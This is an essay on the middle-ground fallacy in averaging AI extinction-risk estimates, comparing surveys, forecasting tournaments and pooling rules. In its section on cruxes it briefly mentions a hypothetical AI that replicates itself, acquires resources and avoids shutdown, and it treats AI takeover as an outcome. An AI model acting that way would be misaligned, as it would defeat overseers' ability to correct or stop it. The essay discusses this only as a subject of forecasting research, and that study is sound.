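# The Argument to Moderation and the Averaging of AI Risk Estimates

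## What the fallacy is and how it enters AI risk estimates

The argument to moderation (*argumentum ad temperantiam*), also called the middle-ground fallacy or the golden-mean fallacy, is the mistake of concluding that a position is correct because it lies between two opposing positions. People are tempted to make it when they have to give an opinion on a dispute between two confident camps, such as the one over how likely artificial intelligence is to destroy humanity. Estimates run from roughly zero to 99%, and a reader with no time to study the matter may well settle for something in between.

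The argument to moderation has two premises, that A and B are the extreme positions and that C lies between them, and it concludes that C is true. The premises describe only where the three positions stand relative to one another, not the thing in dispute.

Suppose trains leave only on the hour, and two travellers disagree about when the last one home leaves. One remembers ten o'clock and the other eleven. A third traveller splits the difference and plans for half past ten, the only one of the three times that cannot be right. If the train leaves at ten, she misses it. The first two could also both be wrong, and the last train may have left at nine. Their disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell from it which one, or whether the time they remember is too early or too late.

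### Compromises that are not fallacies

The name "golden mean" can lead readers to confuse the fallacy with Aristotle's doctrine that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. His doctrine is about character and has no bearing on estimates of train times or extinction risk. Aristotle also didn't find the mean by taking the midpoint. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that if ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds is too little, the trainer will not automatically order six, which may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner.

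Splitting the difference in a bargain isn't fallacious either. If a seller wants 300,000 for a house and a buyer offers 260,000, they can settle on 280,000 without missing a true price, because the price is whatever they agree on. A committee can likewise adopt a risk figure of 10% so that its members can stop arguing and start planning, but they learn nothing about AI by agreeing on it.

Averaging measurements is hard to tell from the fallacy because the arithmetic is identical. A surveyor measures a field twice, gets 99.8 and 100.4 metres, and reports 100.1. She can do this because she knows her instrument errs about equally often in both directions, so the errors tend to cancel. If her tape has shrunk, both readings are too long and so is their average. Anyone who averages a low and a high estimate of AI risk similarly needs to know that one camp errs downward about as far as the other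 errs upward, and there are no past cases of AI causing extinction from which to learn this.

The midpoint can still be a decent hedge, because its distance from the right answer never exceeds the average distance of the two original estimates. Someone who would otherwise pick one of the estimates by coin toss therefore does no worse, on average, by using the midpoint. This doesn't give them a reason to believe that the truth is in the middle.

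A midpoint reached by bad reasoning can still be right. If trains ran every half hour, the third traveller might have been right by luck. Someone who rejects a 10% estimate of AI risk merely because it was reached by splitting the difference makes a mistake too, since other people may have good grounds for the same number.

### The numbers in the AI debate

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Usage varies, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, applies the term to extinction alone. The term reached a wide public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem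 with P(doom)*, cites this estimate alongside a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, that 10% was "not unreasonable". Hinton added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Numbers like these are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. They need not rest on a measured frequency, such as the share of flights that crash. Shendruk thinks this makes the exercise worthless, and that combining the experts' estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one. Her complaint is broader than the charge of arguing to moderation, because she objects to the estimates themselves. The fallacy lies in the step from the estimates to the midpoint, which would be just as bad if both estimates had excellent grounds. She also seems to go too far, since a doctor's guess about a new disease can rest on better or worse reasons even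 without a track record.

The same credence can be written as odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4.

On ordinary questions, forecasters earn trust by having their forecasts scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives rain a 20% chance scores 0.04 if the day stays dry and 0.64 if it rains. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for high accuracy on earlier short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered this work, ties a forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Harford points out that waiting is difficult when the forecast is that everyone will die. Nobody can check which camp has the better score on human extinction,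 and I suspect that is a large part of why splitting the difference is attractive.

In a 2023 exercise, a skeptical group and a concerned group debated AI risk for eight weeks. The skeptical group ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years). The concerned group's median was 20%, more than 160 times as high. Meeting halfway gives (0.12 + 20) / 2 = 10.06%, though other formulas for combining the two estimates give quite different answers.

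### Choosing the extremes chooses the answer

Shendruk lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at above 95%. Replacing the concerned group's 20% with 95% raises the midpoint to 47.56%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI and the only change is whose estimate is used as the upper end.

Many estimates could fill this position. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years "in some circles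 is not an extreme position", though in others it plainly is. The table pairs each of these figures with the skeptics' 0.12% to show the effect of averaging. The figures don't all refer to the same event or period, which is a separate problem.

| High estimate | Figure | Midpoint with 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 20% | 10.06% |
| Gowers's example | 30% | 15.06% |
| Irving | 50% | 25.06% |
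| Yudkowsky (taking "above 95%" as 95%) | 95% | 47.56% |
| Yampolskiy | 99% | 49.56% |

The low estimate hardly affects the midpoint. If the skeptics lowered their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the midpoint with 20% would fall from 10.06% to about 10.00%.

Splitting the difference gives people a reason to exaggerate, and it gives one side far more room to do so than the other. Suppose the concerned group knows that a minister will take the midpoint, and it wants her to end up at 20%, its honest view. It can announce 39.88%, because the midpoint of that and the skeptics' 0.12% is 20%. The skeptics want her to end up at 0.12%. If the concerned group announces 20%, the skeptics would have to announce minus 19.76%, which is not a probability. The lowest they can go is zero, which still leaves her at 10%.

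A reader commenting on the newsletter Not Boring suspects that people in many debates take extreme stances to shift what others regard as the middle ground. This suspicion doesn't show that any particular forecaster inflates a number. But averaging would be a poor method even if everybody were honest, because it gives most of the influence to whoever has the highest estimate.

It also ignores everyone whose estimate falls between the extremes. According to the newsletter Slow Boring, relatively few of the people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and most of their opponents aren't really optimists. Shendruk lists five people: Sam Altman of OpenAI at above zero, Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80%, and Yudkowsky. The midpoint of zero and 95% is 47.5%, which none of the five gave as an estimate.

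It is also not obvious that the debate has two ends. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 forum post, sorts the participants into three clusters. "Doomers" fear that AI will end the world, "boosters" fear that regulation will stop AI from saving it, and "realists" worry about what powerful people will do with AI to everyone else. Boosters and realists both disagree with doomers about extinction, while boosters and doomers both disagree with realists about whether human-level AI could arrive within a few years. The realists are therefore not the moderate group on either question. Commenters replied that even three clusters are too simple, because the heads of the big AI companies take extinction seriously and build the technology anyway. This is a reasonable objection, and it makes the choice of two endpoints look even more arbitrary.

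### A middling credence is not a middling hypothesis

Suppose the third traveller thinks the train is equally likely to leave at ten o'clock or eleven. She is unsure which of two timetables is right, but she doesn't believe the train leaves at half past ten. She should be on the platform by ten.

A 10% credence in AI catastrophe can work the same way. Suppose someone gives 20% credence to the hypothesis that AI is very dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe, and 80% to the hypothesis that it is nearly safe, with a 0.1% chance. Her overall probability is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 10.08%, almost exactly the midpoint of the pair in the running example. She thinks AI is probably nearly safe but might be very dangerous, so her 10% doesn't express a belief that it is moderately dangerous.

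Her neighbour also says 10%, but he has ruled out both of her hypotheses and is sure that the danger is moderate, so they will react differently to new evidence. A result that is four times as likely if AI is very dangerous as if it is nearly safe would move her odds on the dangerous hypothesis from 1:4 to 1:1 and raise her overall probability to about 25%. He would stay at 10% unless the result bore on his own hypothesis.

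The two states of mind may also call for different policies. If the danger is moderate, there is a case for steady, moderate precautions. If it is either tiny or enormous but we don't know which, it is very valuable to find out and to avoid irreversible steps until then. A bare "10%" doesn't distinguish the two states of mind, so whoever reports the number should say which one they mean.

In *AI's "No Fate" Future*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) comes close to the first, which is doubt about which camp is right. After considering the views of the alarmed researchers and LeCun, he concludes that nobody knows. He writes that there is a chance of the worst and also "a chance that there's no chance". Although he calls his method triangulation, which sounds like an argument to moderation, his conclusion doesn't commit him to a medium-sized danger.

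### The inference in print

Inferring that AI risk is moderate merely because there are two camps is easier to recognise as a habit of thought than to attribute to a particular writer. The closest published examples add something to this inference.

The Week (2024) contrasted predictions of an AI utopia with Yudkowsky's warning that everyone will die, and suggested that the truth "may lie somewhere in between". This framing matches the fallacy exactly, but the article hedged its claim and gave a reason for it, which is that new technologies have often turned out that way. Its example is the car, which never flew but did become faster, safer and more efficient. This evidence is weak, because one technology is a small sample and people who fear AI do so because they think it is unlike a car. Still, it is some evidence, and a reader can dispute it by looking at the history of technology.

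Another commenter on Not Boring wrote about regulation that "the only solution is somewhere in the middle of the two extremes", fearing that heavy rules would hand the benefits to other countries and that no rules might get everyone killed. A policy can sensibly balance two dangers, but these fears are not a reason to conclude that the probability of catastrophe is moderate.

Quartz also opens with two camps, one promising salvation and the other warning of extinction, and then recommends a view between them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is "normal technology", important but gradual in its effects. The argument rests on how earlier technologies spread. Factory owners needed years of experiment with layouts and training before electric power made them more productive, and societies had decades to respond. Whether AI will follow the same course is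 open to dispute, but the argument doesn't depend on the view being in the middle. It would remain if every sentence about the two camps were removed. Any middle estimate of AI risk can be tested the same way, by removing all mention of who holds the extremes and checking whether any reason for the number remains.

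## Checking that the estimates can be combined

A figure between two estimates is meaningful only if both estimates are about the same thing. Suppose one doctor says a patient has a 5% chance of dying during an operation, and another says he has a 30% chance of dying within ten years. The doctors may not disagree at all, and the midpoint, 17.5%, doesn't estimate the chance of either outcome.

AI risk figures often reach the public without the details needed to combine them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic of September 2026, when millions of people came across odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for an AI catastrophe. Anyone who wants to average such numbers first has to find out which catastrophe each forecaster meant, by what date and on what assumptions, and then who chose the forecasters and why they disagree. This order is useful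 because forecasters who have different events or dates in mind can easily seem to disagree about AI.

### The same event

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity this century. Some questions were about extinction, and others were about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the medians for AI.

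| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 1.69% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people | 2.13% | 12% | 7.07% |

A careless writer could take the superforecasters' figure from the first row and the experts' figure from the second, and report that estimates of AI doom run from 0.38% to 12%. The experts' estimate would then look 32 times as high as the superforecasters', when it is about 8 times as high for extinction and about 6 times as high for the lesser catastrophe. The midpoint of this false range, 6.19%, is not an estimate of the probability of either event. The opposite mistake, pairing 2.13% with 3%, would make the two groups seem to nearly agree.

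Some definitions of "doom" also include outcomes in which everyone survives. In the 2023 debate between the skeptical and concerned groups, a collapse short of extinction counted as an existential catastrophe only if annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, instead asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording could cover a future in which billions of people lived comfortably while AI systems made every important decision, but the debate's definition could not. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, so the lower number was not a sign of optimism.

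The risk of an AI takeover can be much larger than the risk of extinction from one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time, so a 20% chance of takeover would mean only a 5% chance of extinction by that route. Writers often drop this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that definitions of doom vary, but it gives one of the mean answers from the survey by Grace and colleagues, 14.4%, as a risk of extinction and leaves out disempowerment.

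The choice of event also affects how far apart the two camps are. When FRI asked the debaters how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That 32-fold gap is still large, but the gap on existential catastrophe was more than 160-fold.

### The same date

Hubinger's estimate from September 2026 was above 10% for the next decade, while the two estimates in the running example cover the period to 2100. Even if he meant exactly 10%, his figure for 2100 depends on the risk in later decades. It is still 10% if the danger passes after the first decade, but 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, if every later decade is as dangerous as the first. His estimate is compatible with both, so nobody can put it on the same scale as the debaters' estimates without asking him.

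Forecasters don't generally expect the risk to stay constant, either. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public at intervals. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel gave probabilities, under two scenarios, for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are the experts' medians.

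| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that. Extending the earlier rate to the end of the century would give 14%, but the experts estimated 10%. If a source gives a figure for 2050 only, looking for another source is safer than extrapolating.

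The date of a forecast matters too. The skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% both come from the spring of 2023, so they are comparable. Averaging either with a LEAP figure would mix judgments from before and after three years of fast progress in AI.

### The same conditions

The 2% and 10% in the last column might look like the views of two camps. In fact they are one panel's answers to two questions, and each answer holds only if its scenario comes true. To get an overall probability, we have to weight each by the chance of its scenario. Treating the two scenarios as the only possibilities, and writing p for the chance of rapid progress:

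P(catastrophe) = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%

If p is 25%, the result is 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%. The midpoint of the two figures is 6%, which is correct only for someone who thinks rapid and slow progress are equally likely. Each extra ten percentage points of probability on rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the result, so a person who is sure of rapid progress should say 10%.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Progress could fall between the two scenarios, and combining medians in this way is only approximate. Suppose three experts give 1%, 2% and 9% under slow progress and 40%, 4% and 10%, respectively, under rapid progress. Their medians are 2% and 10%, the same as the panel's. If all three put the chance of rapid progress at 25%, their overall probabilities are 10.75%, 2.5% and 9.25%. The median of those is 9.25%, whereas applying the formula to the two medians gives 4%. Anyone who has the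 individual answers should calculate each person's overall probability before taking the median.

The wording of a survey question can also make an estimate conditional. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions in the survey by Grace and colleagues required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. A researcher who doubts this would give a lower estimate without the assumption.

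In the running example, a condition of this kind would change the estimates very little. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, assuming its arrival would raise the skeptics' figure from 0.12% to about 0.13% and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%.

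### A known sample

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%, the mean 34.1%, and the range 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so it fails the check on the event. Even if it had, the choice of respondents would be a problem, since people go to a summit on existential risk because they think the risk is serious. The organisers themselves said this probably pushed the figures up.

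One critic argued that the invitations favoured a single intellectual cluster, which he put at maybe 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that attendees had memos by its leading figures to read before they took the poll. An organiser accepted that the event selected for people focused on existential risk, but replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got prominence, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Another critic asked whether the sharpest dissenters, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, had been invited. The 25% figure is therefore a fair summary of what 59 people at one event thought, but it is doubtful as a summary of what "AI safety leaders" think.

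*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from one that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, while the Harvard audience's median before the event was in the 40–60% band. Self-selection is one likely reason for the difference. The paper lists others, including a change in wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and the two years or more between the surveys. Averaging the two medians would combine the estimates of published researchers with those of people who chose to attend an event about AI risk.

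The mailing list is the better sample because we know who was on it. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. Researchers disagree about whether those 15% resemble the rest. Dietterich was on the list but declined because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

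In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". She adds that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That number therefore can't be due to AI safety enthusiasts being more likely to take the survey.

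This doesn't account for people who, like Dietterich, stayed away because of their opinions. Grace mentions a tiny poll suggesting that they might be 10% of the non-respondents, which would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the median for everyone invited would be the respondents' 45th percentile, which is still 5%. The weak point is the assumption that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, since they make up three quarters of everyone invited and nobody knows their opinions.

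Even in a good sample, answers depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues showed each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

| What AI might cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, through future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
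| The same, through future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. The means were also two or three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers, so combining one group's mean with another's median would be misleading. Answers about timing depended even more on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't reach even odds for every occupation until 2116.

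The format of the answer may matter most, at least for the public. As part of the XPT, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

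The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change had the effect. We also don't know how much experts' answers would shift. Grace argues that a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. This seems right, although smaller distortions are still possible. It is therefore better to avoid combining a percentage from one survey with a "1 in X" figure from another.

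The 5% from the survey by Grace and colleagues is also getting old, since it describes opinion in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the new results should be out soon, but they don't seem to have appeared.

The samples in the running example are unusual in a different way, because FRI chose the participants for their answers. It recruited skeptics who had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT, and concerned people whom it expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. This made sense for a study of disagreement, but 0.12% and 20% don't describe the opinion of any wider population. FRI also deliberately left out people with estimates in between, so the midpoint of 10.06% falls in a gap created by the recruitment.

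### A known source of disagreement

The two groups did at least answer the same question at the same time, so their disagreement is real. FRI designed the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. FRI had reason to think that ordinary debate wouldn't be enough. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the XPT neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

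The project ran in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group, during which each had to summarise the other's views.

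The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*.

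Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They may instead have expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts with a 25% estimate that AI will cause the catastrophe, and who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). They must average to her starting estimate, because otherwise she should have changed it already. The event would have been a strong crux by the project's standards, although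 it is only 5–10% as informative as an oracle who reveals whether AI causes the catastrophe.

The participants and the research team proposed about 250 ideas. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics put little trust in theoretical arguments for AI risk, but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The much-debated near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux for either group. One of the most informative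 questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds.

The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population through misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30% among the skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. But FRI changed the list of outcomes as well as the deadline, so we can't say how much of the agreement comes from each change. And someone who needs a figure for the risk of extinction by 2100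 can't use the midpoint of 35%.

The remaining disagreement was a difference in worldview. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One reader of FRI's summary suggested that they have little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can just point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

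Taking the midpoint of 0.12% and 20% weights these two worldviews equally, and nothing in the eight weeks of debate supports equal weights over any others.

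## Choosing a rule for combining the figures

Someone who trusts the two camps equally still has to choose a pooling rule, which is a formula for combining several probabilities into one. The common pooling rules give very different answers for 0.12% and 20%.

The arithmetic mean of probabilities is their sum divided by their number, so for these two estimates it is the midpoint, 10.06%. The median is the middle estimate, which is also the midpoint when there are only two. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The skeptics' odds are 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 0.0012, and the concerned group's are 0.25. Their product is about 0.0003, and its square root is about 0.0173, which converts to a probability of 0.0173 / 1.0173, or 1.7%.

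Adding Yudkowsky's 95% as a third estimate separates all three rules.

| Pooling rule | 0.12% and 20% | 0.12%, 20% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 10.06% | 38.4% |
| Median | 10.06% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 15.2% |

The geometric mean gives a lower figure than the arithmetic mean when estimates differ, so people can pick whichever formula gives the result they want. A figure is principled only if its user states what the formula assumes about the forecasters and those assumptions fit the case. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out these assumptions for the common rules and checks them in simulations where the true probability is known. A rule that was exactly right in one situation could be badly wrong in another.

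### When to average and when to multiply

Averaging is correct if exactly one of the estimates is right and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a claim about "Cambridge" that is 30% likely to be true of the English city and 80% likely to be true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either city, the claim is 55% likely to be true. Similarly, if one of the two camps has the right probability of AI catastrophe, and each camp is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.06%. Splitting the difference gives the same number, but here it follows from a stated assumption that critics can dispute.

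Multiplying is correct if the experts start from a shared prior (the probability they held before seeing their evidence) and each adds independent evidence. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen imagines two experts who start at 50% and separately come down to 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 9 to 1. The combined probability is therefore 10%, lower than either expert's own. If they had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%.

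The formula for two experts is:

pooled odds = (odds 1 × odds 2) / prior odds

The division is needed because each expert's odds already include the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. In the running example, the result depends very strongly on the prior.

| Shared prior | Combined probability from 0.12% and 20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

With a prior of 10%, the skeptics must have found very strong evidence against a catastrophe, and the concerned group only weak evidence for one. With a prior of 0.1%, the skeptics must have found very little evidence, which if anything slightly favors a catastrophe, while the concerned group must have found strong evidence for one, so the combined figure is higher than both estimates. Assuming that the answer must lie between 0.12% and 20% rules out this second case.

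However, the formula is a poor fit for the two groups in the 2023 debate. The groups had debated each other for weeks, and forecasters who share arguments are not independent. If one argument moved both groups, multiplying would count it twice. Their different worldviews also suggest that they didn't start from a shared prior.

No formula that uses only the forecasts gives the right answer in every case. The philosopher Toby Ord imagines a game in which a jack, a queen and a king are dealt to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. This means neither of them holds the king, so the third player is certain to win. Any average of the two forecasts is 50%. The multiplication formula, with the correct prior of one in three, gives only 67%, because the two players' evidence isn't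 independent in the way the formula requires.

A case that suits the geometric mean of odds is harder to find. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right for two experts with independent evidence and a prior of 50% who are overconfident and report the square of the odds they should. In the running example, the skeptics should then have said 3.35% and the concerned group 33.3%, and multiplying those odds gives 1.7%. Few people would defend a 50% prior for human extinction, so this is a weak reason to report 1.7%.

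A better reason is that nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people with the same prior who are trying to learn a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically, they get the same result as one person who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so they get the direction of the evidence right but understate its strength. This wastes information if the samples are separate, but it is a sensible precaution when they might overlap.

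### The dispute over the geometric mean

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who has written a series of posts on combining forecasts, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. One of his arguments is that it satisfies external Bayesianity. Neyman and Roughgarden explain in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that this roughly means it doesn't matter whether the experts update on new evidence before their forecasts are pooled or the pooled forecast is updated afterwards.

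Suppose both camps agree that a new experimental result is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Each camp multiplies its odds by four, so the skeptics move to about 0.48% and the concerned group to 50%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 6.5%, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by four. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is inconsistent, giving 25.2% if the camps update before averaging and 30.9% if they average before updating.

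This is less of a problem for the arithmetic mean than it looks, because the mistake was to keep the weights equal after learning the result. If exactly one group is right, the result is also evidence about which one, since the concerned group gave it a higher probability than the skeptics did. The weights should therefore shift from 50–50 to about 61–39 in the concerned group's favour, and updating first with those weights also gives 30.9%.

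Sevilla's other main argument is that the arithmetic mean almost ignores very low estimates. If the skeptics cut their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the midpoint barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.7% to 0.17%. An expert with good grounds for such a small number presumably knows something, and it seems wrong to ignore that knowledge.

Mennen replies that the expert may also be unreliable, and that there is no limit to how far one bad estimate can drag an average of log-odds. Averaging log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The lack of a limit matters when people have a reason to exaggerate. If a minister uses the geometric mean and the concerned group says 20%, the skeptics can bring her estimate down to their honest figure of 0.12% by announcing 0.00058%. If the skeptics announce 0.12% instead, the concerned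 group can bring her estimate up to 20% by announcing about 98%. The geometric mean therefore removes the advantage that the high side has under the midpoint, but it does so by letting both sides manipulate the result.

Mennen's main objection is that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In one example, exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be one third, which is what averaging the probabilities gives. The geometric mean of odds gives about 32.5% for each, for a total of about 97%.

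The shortfall can be larger for AI risk. Suppose the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.10% for AI that escapes human control and 0.02% for deliberate misuse, while the concerned group's 20% consists of 5% and 15%. Pooling each part geometrically gives 0.72% and 0.59%, a total of 1.31%, while pooling the totals gives 1.7%. The arithmetic mean gives 10.06% both ways. A commenter suggested rescaling the pooled probabilities so that they add up. Mennen answered that the pooled probability of A would then predictably rise whenever someone also asked the experts about B and C, and asking more questions shouldn't make A more likely. This seems right to me, and it is a real problem for anyone who wants to break a risk into parts.

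He also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log-odds. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $30 billion if the catastrophe happened. Its expected benefit is $36 million if the skeptics are right and $6 billion if the concerned group is right. A minister who gives each camp an even chance of being right expects a benefit of about $3 billion, the same as if she used 10.06%, so she should pay. If she used 1.7%, she would expect about $0.5 billion and refuse.

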